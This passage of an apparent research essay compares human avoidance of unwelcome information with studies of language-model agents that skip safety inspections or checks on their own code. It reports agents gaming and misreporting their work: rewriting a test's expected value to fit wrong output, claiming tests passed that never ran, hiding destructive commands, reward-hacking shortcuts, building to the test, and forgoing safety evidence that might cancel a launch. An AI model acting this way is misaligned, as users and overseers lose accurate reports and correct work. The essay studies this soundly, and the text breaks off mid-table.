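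*Ignorance by choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind, found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. It concludes that the evidence is consistent with people seeking excuses that let them keep a positive view of themselves.

### The ostrich effect

People also avoid bad news that concerns only themselves. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, model an investor who hears how the stock market has moved and therefore expects their portfolio to have changed by $p$. The investor can easily check the exact figure now or wait to receive it later.

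Looking has two effects in the model. It multiplies the immediate emotional impact by $1+\alpha$, and it makes the investor get used to the change sooner. An investor who doesn't look feels $p$ now and a further fraction $\theta$ of it later. If feelings are proportional to gains and losses, the advantage of looking now is

$$(1+\alpha)\,p - (p+\theta p) = (\alpha-\theta)\,p.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\theta=0.2$, an investor who looks feels an expected loss of 10 as −15 and an expected gain of 10 as 15. For an investor who doesn't look, the figures are −12 and 12. The investor should therefore look only after good news. Risk aversion extends the avoidance to neutral news, because learning the exact figure is then an unpleasant gamble. In the Scandinavian and American data that Karlsson and colleagues examined, investors checked their portfolios less often when markets were falling or flat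 than when they were rising.

In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) tested the effect on 100,000 retirement accounts at the investment company Vanguard in 2007 and 2008. They picked accounts whose owners received no quarterly statements by post, so logins would give a fuller record of when people checked. Logins fell by 9.5% after a day on which the market declined. The median investor logged in on 36 days over the two years and traded on only one, so most logins weren't for trading.

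Logging in takes as long after a fall as after a rise. The information could be less useful after a fall, but investors looking for bargains should log in more at those times. The strongest evidence is that investors who held only bonds logged in more when the stock market was down than when it was up, presumably because a fall in shares made their own choice look good. This comes close to a test of the third condition, because looking took the same effort but people expected to see something different.

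After the rare one-day falls of more than about 3%, however, investors logged in more than after a day with no change. The World Economic Forum's *What is the 'ostrich effect'* (2018) describes research on bank account logins that also found people avoiding bad news, and the costs and benefits of the information did not explain this avoidance.

### Keeping a future self ignorant

Investors who showed a strong ostrich effect also traded less in falling markets. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that this might have protected some of them from selling at a bad time. Someone who expects to panic has a reason not to look, even if the information would be useful to a calmer person.

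Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) analysed a related motive in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*. Their agent can consume something that may harm it later and can learn the size of the harm for free. But its preferences change over time because it gives extra weight to whatever is immediate.

For example, suppose that smoking tomorrow would bring pleasure worth 4 and later harm worth either 6 or 14, with equal probability. Today the person gives pleasure and harm the same weight, so they don't want to smoke tomorrow in either case. But tomorrow they will count the harm at only half its size. If they learn nothing beforehand, the expected harm of 10 will count as 5, which is more than the pleasure of 4, so they won't smoke. If they learn that the harm is 6, it will count as 3 and they will smoke, a net loss of 2 by today's standards. If they learn that it is 14, it will count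 as 7 and they won't smoke. The two cases are equally likely, so by today's standards the free information is worth −1 on average.

A different premise of Good's theorem fails here, because the person can't rely on later making the decision that is best by their present preferences. The result they need to avoid is the reassuring one, that smoking is less harmful than they feared. So whether a result is unwelcome depends on how it would affect the person's current goals, not on whether it is bad news in the ordinary sense.

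### How avoidance can be learned

An agent can avoid an observation without calculating any of these values. Byrnes explains how searching for bad news can itself be discouraging. In his model, the brain roughly adds up the valence of the parts of a thought. A person working out how to open a coconut keeps the thought "and then the coconut is open" in mind while looking for the steps that lead there, and this attractive ending makes the search appealing enough to continue. When someone looks for flaws in their own widget, the imagined failure makes each step of the search unappealing, and they are likely to stop at the slightest excuse.

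People also learn what such searches lead to, so if reading a good counterargument often leads to doubt, and doubt is unpleasant, the idea of reading one becomes unpleasant too. Byrnes thinks this is why organisations give the job of finding flaws to a separate "red team", whose members want the plan to fail. He admits an exception in the case of a parent whose child is late, who may think of one disaster after another without wanting any to be true. He thinks anxiety forces the parent's attention onto the subject, however unpleasant the thoughts are.

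In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander speculates that avoidance is a reinforced habit. Like Byrnes in the story of Ned and the spider, he supposes that reward trains the parts of the brain that control behaviour but not those that form beliefs. Turning to look at a yellowish blob that might be a lion involves both, because it is a behaviour whose purpose is to form a belief. Most people would look, but someone who dreads finding out that they are behind on their taxes may not open their budgeting program, and each day they leave it closed spares them some distress. Alexander suggests that even if reward shapes only a small part of how people think about their taxes, it could still teach them not to check.

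The two accounts differ in how closely the avoidance follows the agent's expectations. On Byrnes's account, a person flinches from a particular result they can imagine, so they would look if they expected a better one. A reinforced habit can spread further, as when someone stops opening any letter from the tax office, even one they expect to contain a refund. That person no longer meets the third condition, although the habit may have begun as deliberate avoidance.

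Both accounts assume that looking would change what the person believes. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes a model in which it might not. In this model, the mind calculates an accurate posterior, then unconsciously accepts whichever belief has the highest expected value. In one example, the evidence gives only a 20% probability that the climate is changing dramatically. Accepting that claim is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, or 3.6 on average. If accepting the opposite claim is worth only 2, the person sincerely believes that the climate is changing dramatically. Such a person has less need to avoid evidence, because they can see it and still believe what suits them. Rigoli notes that researchers still dispute whether motivation affects belief at all.

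Dana, Weber and Kuang's results suggest that evidence often constrains people once they have seen it. Of the choosers who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the other player's, 75% chose the fair option. Alexander similarly argues that reward can't fully control beliefs about taxes, because otherwise people could train themselves to believe they had already paid. Avoidance is most useful to an agent that can't persuade itself to disregard what it has seen, such as a planner behind a one-way interface.

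## Whether language models look for unwelcome evidence

Language models increasingly make decisions in which checking the evidence first could bring bad news. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested whether they avoid such news, as people often do. The paper's benchmark, SAFE, puts a model in charge of launching a product and lets it decide whether to look at safety evidence first.

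### The choice to inspect

In each scenario, the model plays a professional, such as a clinical director deciding whether to launch an emergency triage assistant. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and cancelling earns 0. In the first stage, the model either inspects the evidence or skips it and launches at once. If it inspects the evidence, it chooses in the second stage whether to halt the launch, proceed, or proceed with a partial fix.

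The 900 scenarios cover five fields of work and vary four things:

- The probability that inspection will reveal an issue is 10%, 40% or 70%.
- The severity of a possible issue has four levels, from a documentation error that affects nobody to a systematic bias against a protected group.
- Inspecting costs 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. In a fifth, "Extreme" condition, asking for the evidence triggers a mandatory review that may cancel the project.
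- The evidence is a named report on offer, a named report that may or may not be in the files, or a mass of background records.

Tafveez ran each scenario five times with each of four models. When a named report was available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%.

Severity had the largest effect. Between the lowest and highest levels, o3's inspection rate rose from 15% to 89% and Sonnet's from 51% to 98%. Inspection fell as it required giving up more points, though Opus hardly changed. Probability mattered much less. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet, and o3 inspected slightly less often at 70% than at 40%.

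The models usually halted when a finding called for it. Opus and Sonnet always did, GPT-5.5 did in 93.8% of cases, and o3 did in 88.0%. So when a model skipped an inspection, it often missed a warning it would have heeded.

### What the points recommend

Skipping is not always a mistake. Assume that every issue found would have caused the launch to fail, that launches fail for no other reason, and that inspection never misses an issue. If the probability of an issue is $p$, skipping earns $100(1-p)-150p$ on average. A model that inspects at cost $c$ and halts if it finds an issue earns $100(1-p)-c$. Inspecting therefore gains

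$$150p - c.$$

| Probability of an issue | Cost 0 | Cost 10 | Cost 30 | Cost 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 5 | −15 | −45 |
| 40% | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 70% | 105 | 95 | 75 | 45 |

A model is right to skip looking when the probability is 10% and looking takes 30 points off its score. If the probability is 70% and looking takes off 60 points, skipping is a mistake that loses the model 45 points on average.

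The assumption is too strong for mild issues. A documentation error that affects nobody needs no fix, so a model that pays to find it wastes its points. Suppose more generally that an issue causes a failure with probability $q$. Launching with a known issue earns $100-250q$ on average, so a model should halt only if $q$ is above 40%, and inspecting gains

$$p\,\max(0,\;250q-100) - c.$$

The prompts describe how severe an issue might be but don't give $q$, so the model has to guess it.

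This makes the low response to probability harder to interpret. Suppose that issues at the two higher severity levels always cause a failure and those at the two lower levels never do. Inspecting is then worthwhile in 38% to 54% of the scenarios with a cost in points, depending on whether the model inspects when it would neither gain nor lose points by doing so. By that standard, o3's overall rate is about right, and Opus inspects roughly twice as often as the points justify. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% should increase inspection by only 25 percentage points, not far above the 21 that Tafveez found for Sonnet. But the points don't account for patients, and a hospital may well prefer a model that inspects more often than they justify. The severity assumption also doesn't explain why o3 inspected less at 70% than at 40%.

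Models can handle such trade-offs when they have all the numbers. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave models a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize. A model can open a box at once, or first check whether a box holds the prize, but each check shrinks the prize by a fixed fraction. If there are two boxes, with a 70% and a 30% chance of holding a prize worth 1, opening the likelier box at once earns 0.7 on average. If a check shrinks the prize to 0.8, checking either box reveals where the prize is and earns 0.8, so the model should check. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model, could follow the best policy when the prompt stated the probabilities.

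Models did worse when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. In a task where they could answer a question from memory or pay to look up information, their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. A statistical correction reduced the gap to 3 points. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026) studies agents that buy evidence at different prices and finds that they have similar trouble judging when they already have enough. A model may therefore skip a useful check because it misjudges the check's value, not because the result might be unwelcome.

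### Cost, duty and the threat of cancellation

If models avoid evidence of problems, they should inspect less often when they must fix whatever they find. Tafveez tested this in 50 scenarios by varying the number of points deducted for inspecting (0 or 60) and the consequences of finding a problem. The table gives the share of runs in which each model inspected.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
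|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, with a duty to fix issues that may delay or cancel the project | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Cost of 60, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Cost of 60, with the same duty | 55% | Little change | 96% | Little change |

The cost reduced inspection sharply in every model. The duty reduced it only in o3 and, slightly, in Sonnet, mostly because of the threat to the project. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the words about delay and cancellation, o3 inspected in 86% of the cases where inspection was free, and Sonnet in 96%. When inspection cost 60 points, the duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus inspect more, the opposite of what we would expect if they were avoiding unwelcome evidence. Tafveez suggests that the duty may have made inspection look like part of the procedure rather than optional.

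In the main benchmark's Extreme condition, which also threatened cancellation, GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet almost always inspected. That condition deducted no points for inspecting, so the result fits the table, where the same three models mostly inspected when the review lost them no points.

Tafveez concludes that costs and threats to the payoff explain skipping the review better than a wish not to know does. This seems right for GPT-5.5 and Opus but is less clear for o3. When the review was free, o3 always looked if a finding had no consequences, but usually didn't if a finding might cancel the launch. It gave up free evidence because of what a bad result might lead to, which comes close to deliberate avoidance whether or not knowing is unpleasant in itself.

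Skipping the check could also be a sound calculation. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a harmless issue, and finding it would cancel the project. Looking then loses 40 points on average, even though the check itself deducts none. As with the factory inspector who pays only for faults found in a test, the payoff depends on whether the model looked. But if the issue is certain to cause a failure, the threat of cancellation is no reason to skip the check, because the model should halt the launch anyway.

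The percentages in this experiment don't show how often models skip in general. Tafveez chose some of the scenarios because models had already inspected less in them.

### What changes a decision and what a model mentions

Tafveez also took scenarios in which a model had skipped, changed one feature of each, and asked the model again. Each change had 23 to 45 usable cases per model, except that Opus had none for the removal of a duty.

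| Change | Decisions that switched to inspecting | New explanations that mention the change |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection made free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| Possible issue made more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| Probability raised to 70% | o3 9%, GPT-5.5 19%, Sonnet 30%, Opus 66% | Sonnet 92–97% |
| Background records replaced by a named report | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| Duty to fix issues removed | GPT-5.5 0%, Sonnet 8%, o3 64% | Often missing |

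The models' explanations were a poor guide to what affected their decisions. Sonnet nearly always mentioned the higher probability but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Presenting the evidence as a named report changed about half or more of the decisions, yet many explanations did not mention the report. Across the whole benchmark, at least 74% of matched scenarios gave the same decision either way, so this presentation seems to matter mainly when a model is close to indifferent.

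The comparison in the last row, where o3 again looks like an exception, is uneven. GPT-5.5 had always inspected when a free review came with a duty, so its 23 skipped cases presumably all carried the 60-point deduction too, and removing the duty left that deduction in place. But o3 had often skipped free reviews, where the duty and the threat attached to it were the only deterrent. Tafveez attributes o3's result to its general sensitivity to thresholds and acknowledges that the selected cases lean towards those where the deduction discouraged inspection.

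No model explained a skip by saying that it would be better off not knowing. A separate model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, classified 99–100% of the explanations for skipping as weighing expected costs and benefits. It checked for claimed benefits of ignorance first, so the order of its checks can't have hidden such cases. But it counted only explanations that openly described ignorance as useful, and every prompt included numbers that encouraged a cost-benefit answer. Tafveez notes that a model could also have a motive that its explanation omits.

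SAFE is one author's study of four models from two companies. The high-severity level also changes the kind of harm by adding discrimination and legal risk, so its effect doesn't reflect severity alone. More importantly, the model receives a single prompt that offers the inspection and lists the payoffs, so it never has to notice that evidence is missing or that something it has come across deserves a closer look.

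### Agents that ignore a planted solution

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, studied whether agents take that closer look. They placed a complete, correct solution where an agent would come across it during its task, for example in a file called "solution.sh" in its working directory. They did not hide anything or make any threats. They counted a run as *discovery* if the solution's file or command appeared in the agent's context, and as *interaction* if the agent then issued any command that referred to it.

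The researchers used three benchmarks, with ten attempts per task. Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified has real software bugs, and AppWorld has everyday jobs such as managing email through simulated apps. The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further.

| Benchmark | Discovery | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
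| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

In 97.5% of AppWorld runs, gpt-oss-120b read documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but it called the command in 0.5% of runs. Its success rate rose only from 40.5% to 43.1% when the solution was available.

In SAFE the evidence might stop a launch, whereas here it would have completed the task, so the agents had no obvious reason to avoid it. They might still have declined it on purpose because they suspected a trap or thought that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the agents' written reasoning in the three turns after each discovery. It found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as a trap. When agents didn't use the solution, they said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9%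 of cases on any benchmark. On SWE-Bench Verified, more than 96% of the reasoning never mentioned the solution.

An agent could reject the solution without writing down why, so the classification alone can't rule out deliberate avoidance. But other results also point towards inattention. More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b use the solution more often on Terminal-Bench, from 11% of runs at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. It would not obviously do so if the agent were deliberately avoiding the solution. A message at the moment of discovery, asking whether anything it had seen might be relevant, raised the rate from 37% to 53%. When the task instructions included finding and running the file, the agent did so in 95% of runs, so it could use the solution but usually didn't think to.

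An agent's tools also affected interaction. On SWE-Bench Verified, adding a dedicated file editor to a plain command line reduced interaction from 17.4% to 11.3% in one set-up and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another, although agents with the editor solved more tasks. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor go straight to editing, while those without one have to examine their surroundings. Renaming the file to "README.md", a name that agents routinely open, made almost no difference on Terminal-Bench. The researchers also gave agents three kinds of additional training to make them use what they found, but none increased interaction.

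The experiment provides a baseline for claims about motive. If agents ignore information that would solve their task, we can't conclude that an agent was avoiding bad news just because it ignored it.

### Evidence that doesn't change the answer

Research agents also neglect results that they set out to obtain. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b in eight scientific fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled each step of a run, using categories such as hypothesis, test and evidence, and recorded which steps drew on which. In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered some evidence and then did not use it. The agent revised a belief in response to contrary evidence at least once in only 26% of the runs.

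Agents left evidence unused more often in routine work, such as setting up a molecular simulation (82%), than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). If agents ignored evidence mainly to protect a favoured hypothesis, one would expect the reverse. Some results in routine work may need no response, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested more directly whether agents' answers depend on their data. Agents answered questions about biological datasets, and the researchers then removed or reversed the evidence supporting the answers. Rerunning the agent left 98% of answers the same, as did harmless changes such as shuffling the cells and renaming identifiers. But after the researchers removed the evidence for the original answer, Claude agents still earned 77% of the credit for giving it, even though they had registered that the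 evidence was gone. Reversing the evidence often didn't change the answer either. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology, but most agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

An agent may also persist with a line of search because of work it has already done. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten search steps that led to a dead end, and measured whether they switched to a more productive line of search. Control runs began with an equally long record of neutral searches. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs after the neutral record and 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models switched 4 to 17 percentage points less often after the dead end, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no effect.

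People sometimes persist with dead-end work because they feel responsible for it and don't want to admit it was wasted. If models persisted for the same reason, they should switch more readily when the work was someone else's. Xiao and Yu therefore described identical dead-end work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's, and detected no difference in how readily any model switched. The content of the work seems to have influenced the agents regardless of who had produced it.

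## Coding agents that skip or weaken checks on their own work

A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands. It can usually test a program after changing it, so its work includes a *verification step*, a check that could show its work is wrong. In SAFE, a model only had to decide whether to look at existing evidence. A coding agent has to design the check, run it, interpret the result and report it, and it can go wrong at each point.

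### Five failures

Some agents run no checks. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models each build a small task-management program 15 times. An agent could try out the finished program by running a demo script, but Gemini 2.5 Flash never did.

Other agents run checks so weak that a wrong program can pass them. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave agents tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna tested its program with an error allowance larger than the expected movement, so a program that predicted no movement would have passed. Luna's program passed these tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

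A check can also share the error it should catch. In a task about how a material hardens as it deforms, Kimi K3 misinterpreted one of the material's parameters and relied on that misinterpretation both to write the program and to work out the expected answers for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a program is correct when the test and the program share an error. Suppose one program in five is wrong, and a test catches 90% of errors and never flags a correct program. A pass then lowers the probability of an error from 20% to 2.4%. If half the errors are misinterpretations that the test shares, the test catches only 90% of the other half, or 45% of all errors, and the probability of an error after a pass is 12%.

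An agent may also see a failed check and explain it away. In a similar task, one of Kimi K3's tests expected the correct stress, but the program it wrote produced a different value. Instead of correcting the program, Kimi K3 replaced the expected stress with a calculation that matched the wrong output.

Finally, an agent may report a check that it never ran. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with records of what they did. In its creation tasks, the records contradicted six reports. In four of these, the builder claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the code had never run in its final form.

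A list of an agent's commands may not reveal this failure. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent whose change broke a function that the test runner needed. The runner stopped before it reached either of the two requested tests, but the agent still claimed to have fixed the problem.

### How often agents run checks

Canedo gave each of six models the same software design in five formats, such as prose or typed code, and ran three trials per format. Each agent had up to 50 turns to write files, run commands and declare the work finished. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored every program out of 10.

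| Model | Trials in which the agent ran the demo | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 6.55 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 6.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.35 |

Haiku ran the demo more often than GPT-5 but scored lower, which doesn't fully fit Canedo's reading of the demo rate as a sign of a model's capability. The rates sort more neatly by developer, with Anthropic's models highest, OpenAI's in the middle and Google's lowest. This could reflect differences in training, although one program and 15 trials per model aren't enough to establish that. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the compiler about twice per trial, but compiling a program doesn't show whether it works when run.

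False claims about tests seem to be less common. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested 14 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. Each combination ran six scenarios three times. Parikh compared the agent's final message with its command log and counted three kinds of run together:

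- The agent claimed that tests passed without having run any.
- It ran a destructive command and never mentioned it.
- It edited files and then reported almost nothing.

Google's Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 of its 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2. Most combinations never did. These figures are upper limits for claimed tests alone, and the actual counts may be much lower.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also combines skipped checks with other shortcuts. It tested 13 models on tasks that required a sequence of tool operations. A model could skip a verification step, infer the answer from information near the task, or tamper with functions used in its evaluation. The share of runs with a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

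### What a passing test is worth

Agents that do run tests often learn little from them. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed how 73 software features grew over 2 to 10 stages each in real projects. Ten agents built the features one stage at a time in a continuous session, on top of their own earlier code. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never saw the results. The agents passed 62.7% of the first stages but completed only 28.5% of the features.

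The agents finished 74% of the stages with a passing test of their own and 14% with a failing one. The table compares these results with the hidden tests of each stage's new behaviour.

| Stages | Share that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| Agent's last test failed | 45.2% |
| Agent's last test passed | 52.7% |
| Agent's last test passed, after a successful stage | 71.3% |
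| Agent's last test passed, after a failed stage | 24.5% |

By these figures, correct code was only about 1.1 times as likely as faulty code to end with a pass. The same ratio is 1.4 for the factory's lenient test and 9 for the strict one. This is partly because agents tend to stop once their tests pass. An agent that keeps revising its code until then will usually end with a pass even if its tests omit something important, just as the prosecutor with ten leads can usually present an incriminating one.

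Testing every requirement helped only somewhat. Agents passed the hidden tests in 54.9% of stages where their own checks covered all the stated requirements, compared with 42.1% where the checks covered only some. An agent can test the right behaviour and still expect the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every requirement and its checks had passed, but the code failed the hidden tests. The agents had the information they needed to write better tests. In 34 of the stages, a specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the code first got wrong. In another 12, that behaviour could be inferred from the specifications, and in the remaining 14, from the existing code.

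The agents also never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. When they did notice an error, they repaired it in 34 of 50 stages. Claude Opus 5.5 used about 15% of its tool calls for testing, whether or not the previous stage had failed.

Agents also often dismissed failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with one, they attributed the failure to something unrelated or already broken. They could have checked this by running the same test on the code as it stood before the stage, but did so in only 23 of those 321 cases. Some of the dismissals were probably correct, since many stages that ended with a failing test still passed the hidden tests.

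These findings depend on labels that three language models gave to the agents' logs, and one of the three, Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the agents tested. As a check, one researcher labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on 56 of 60 judgements about whether an agent had noticed an earlier error.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied agents that had no memory of their earlier work. Their benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, and the agent doesn't know it is working on a chain. A submission that fails the hidden tests for its request counts as a *silent miss*, because nobody tells the agent that it failed. Ten models completed 51% of the chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus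 5.5.

Small error rates add up over a series of requests. An agent with a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent requests would get all of them right only 36% of the time. Undetected mistakes also make later work harder. Agents failed the same request 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from code with an undetected mistake than when they started from the developers' own code. The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but Cuadron and Gupta found that those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

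Hamdi and colleagues examined what was wrong with such tests. Six models attempted 17 finite element tasks five times each in two harnesses. Language models then judged how the agent had checked its work in the 249 runs that ended with an incorrect program. A run could show several weaknesses.

| Weakness | Share of the 249 runs |
|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases or outputs | 73.1% |
| Tests relied on general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
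| Tests shared an error with the program | 28.5% |
| Agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 12.0% |
| Agent changed the program after its last test | 6.0% |
| Tests tolerated large errors | 4.4% |

The judges did not examine successful runs. Agents may have used equally poor tests on programs that happened to be correct, so the table doesn't show how much each weakness raised the chance of failure.

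### Why the figures differ

The studies measure different things. Canedo's range of 0% to 100% covers only whether agents ran a single demo script, so an agent that tested each part of the program separately but never ran the demo would count as not running it. Wang and colleagues' 94.9% applies only to stages that followed a failure, and Hamdi and colleagues' percentages only to incorrect programs. None of these figures is the share of all work that agents leave unchecked.

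The tasks differ too. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 96.5% of Cuadron and Gupta's requests when it started from the developers' code, but only 83.6% of the first stages in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Since the model was the same, the gap must come from the tasks, the tests or the harness. Harder versions of a task can also lead to more shortcuts, as Thaman found in models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard versions.

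One of Hamdi and colleagues' harnesses accepts a program only if the agent has run some code and the latest run ended without an error. This makes it difficult to submit a program without running anything, but the agent can still submit code other than what it ran. Of the 15 cases in which an agent changed its program after the last test, 14 came from this harness.

Harnesses also affect what agents report. In Parikh's study, a user sometimes insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in another harness. But a different harness doesn't necessarily help an agent find its mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta tried four models in three other harnesses, and none completed more chains.

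Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 date from 2025, so their failure to run a demo is weak evidence about current agents. Weak tests are a more persistent problem, since they also appeared with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

### Cost and training

Limits on time and computation explain little of what these studies found, although an agent short of either might reasonably skip checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped after an average of 12.5 of its 50 turns. Cuadron and Gupta allowed unlimited model calls and two hours of tool use per chain.

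A check can still be worth less to the agent than to its user. An agent that doesn't know about later requests can't account for the damage a mistake will do to them. Like the inspector whose customers bear some of the loss from a faulty part, it could correctly weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a check from its own position and still check too little. But none of these studies shows that agents make this calculation.

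Training may also reward work that only looks finished. If a model earns its reward by passing the available tests, further checking adds nothing to that reward, and the model may learn to aim for the tests instead of the request. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes an agent that did this when asked to build a software library. When the agent could use the tests while working, it put the functionality they covered into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. Without access to the tests, it built too little of the library. The experiment shows that the available tests affected what the agent built, but not how the agent came to aim for them.

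Thaman provides more direct evidence about training. Reinforcement learning was associated with a higher rate of shortcuts, 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero against 0.6% for the model it was compared with, but this result comes from one pair of models. In 72% of the runs with a shortcut, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale. Thaman suggests that models often present shortcuts as legitimate ways to solve the problem.

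A reward for finished-looking work would also help to explain one-sided reports. In the creation and optimisation tasks of *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Carelessness probably contributed too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although one of them had scored 36 and 22, an error that made its work look worse. It also left out four declines in performance that it had recorded for the version it delivered, which made its work look better.

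### Poor test design

The clearest evidence that models are bad at designing tests comes from cases where they had no work of their own to defend. Hamdi and colleagues asked 15 models to write tests from a specification, without running any code. A test succeeded only if it accepted a correct program and rejected programs with known faults. The results show that a model can be good at writing code and poor at checking it. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs 87.1% of the time, the highest rate of the 15, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs only 54.1% of the time, yet 74.3% of its tests succeeded.

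Models also struggle to judge finished code. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review implementations without telling them which model had written each one. They paired each wrong implementation with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Seven models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

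Tests written by programmers can also miss wrong work. Gao describes a request to fix a flush command, which forces waiting output to appear. One model's patch instead triggered a flush after every write but left the command itself doing nothing. The patch passed the project's official test, which wrote some text, called the command, wrote more text, and then checked only that a flush had happened at some point. It failed when Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before calling the command. The patch also crashed on outputs that support writing but not flushing. Hidden tests in other benchmarks may have similar gaps, in which case agents submit more wrong work than those benchmarks record.

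Poor design doesn't explain every undetected mistake. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, agents normally repaired 8–30% of newly failing tests by the next request. When they received a message that verification had failed, they repaired 28–60%. The message didn't identify the fault, so agents could have found some of these mistakes if they had kept looking.

### Avoidance proper

None of these studies separates deliberate avoidance from the other causes, because none varied whether the agent expected a welcome result while keeping the effort the check required and everything else the same. Cuadron and Gupta's reviews and Hamdi and colleagues' test-writing task come closest, because they show that poor checking occurs even when a model has no stake in the result. They don't rule out avoidance when an agent checks its own work.

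Many of the failures also don't look like avoidance. When Kimi K3 built the same misinterpretation into its program and its tests, it had no apparent reason to expect an unwelcome result. Agents may miss errors from earlier stages through simple inattention, since Engländer and colleagues' agents overlooked even a complete solution to their task. Agents can also leave mistakes in place when they have no remembered work to protect. Cuadron and Gupta's agents had no memory of their earlier requests and still left most of the newly failing tests unrepaired.

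Changing a test after it fails raises a different question, because the agent has already made the observation. Kimi K3 may have replaced the correct stress by mistake, or it may have distorted the evidence to finish the task.

The dismissed failures in Wang and colleagues' study are the most plausible examples of avoidance. In those cases, the agent had seen a test fail, so it had reason to suspect a problem. Running the same test on the earlier code would have shown whether the failure was new. In 298 of 321 cases, the agent blamed something else without running that check. This could be avoidance, but it could also be a habit of finishing quickly or a reasonable belief that the project already contained broken tests. These explanations would be easier to separate if we knew how often the same agents ran an equally time-consuming check when they expected a good result.

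## How avoidance can be detected

When an agent doesn't run a check, its log shows the omission but not the reason. The reason may be the time or effort required, ignorance, inattention, habit or avoidance. To find out which, researchers can change one feature of the agent's situation at a time and count how often it then runs the check.

| Why the agent doesn't check | Check made cheaper | More at stake | Neutral reminder of the check | Good result made more likely |
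|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | More checks | More checks | No change | No change |
| Ignorance | No change | No change | More checks | No change |
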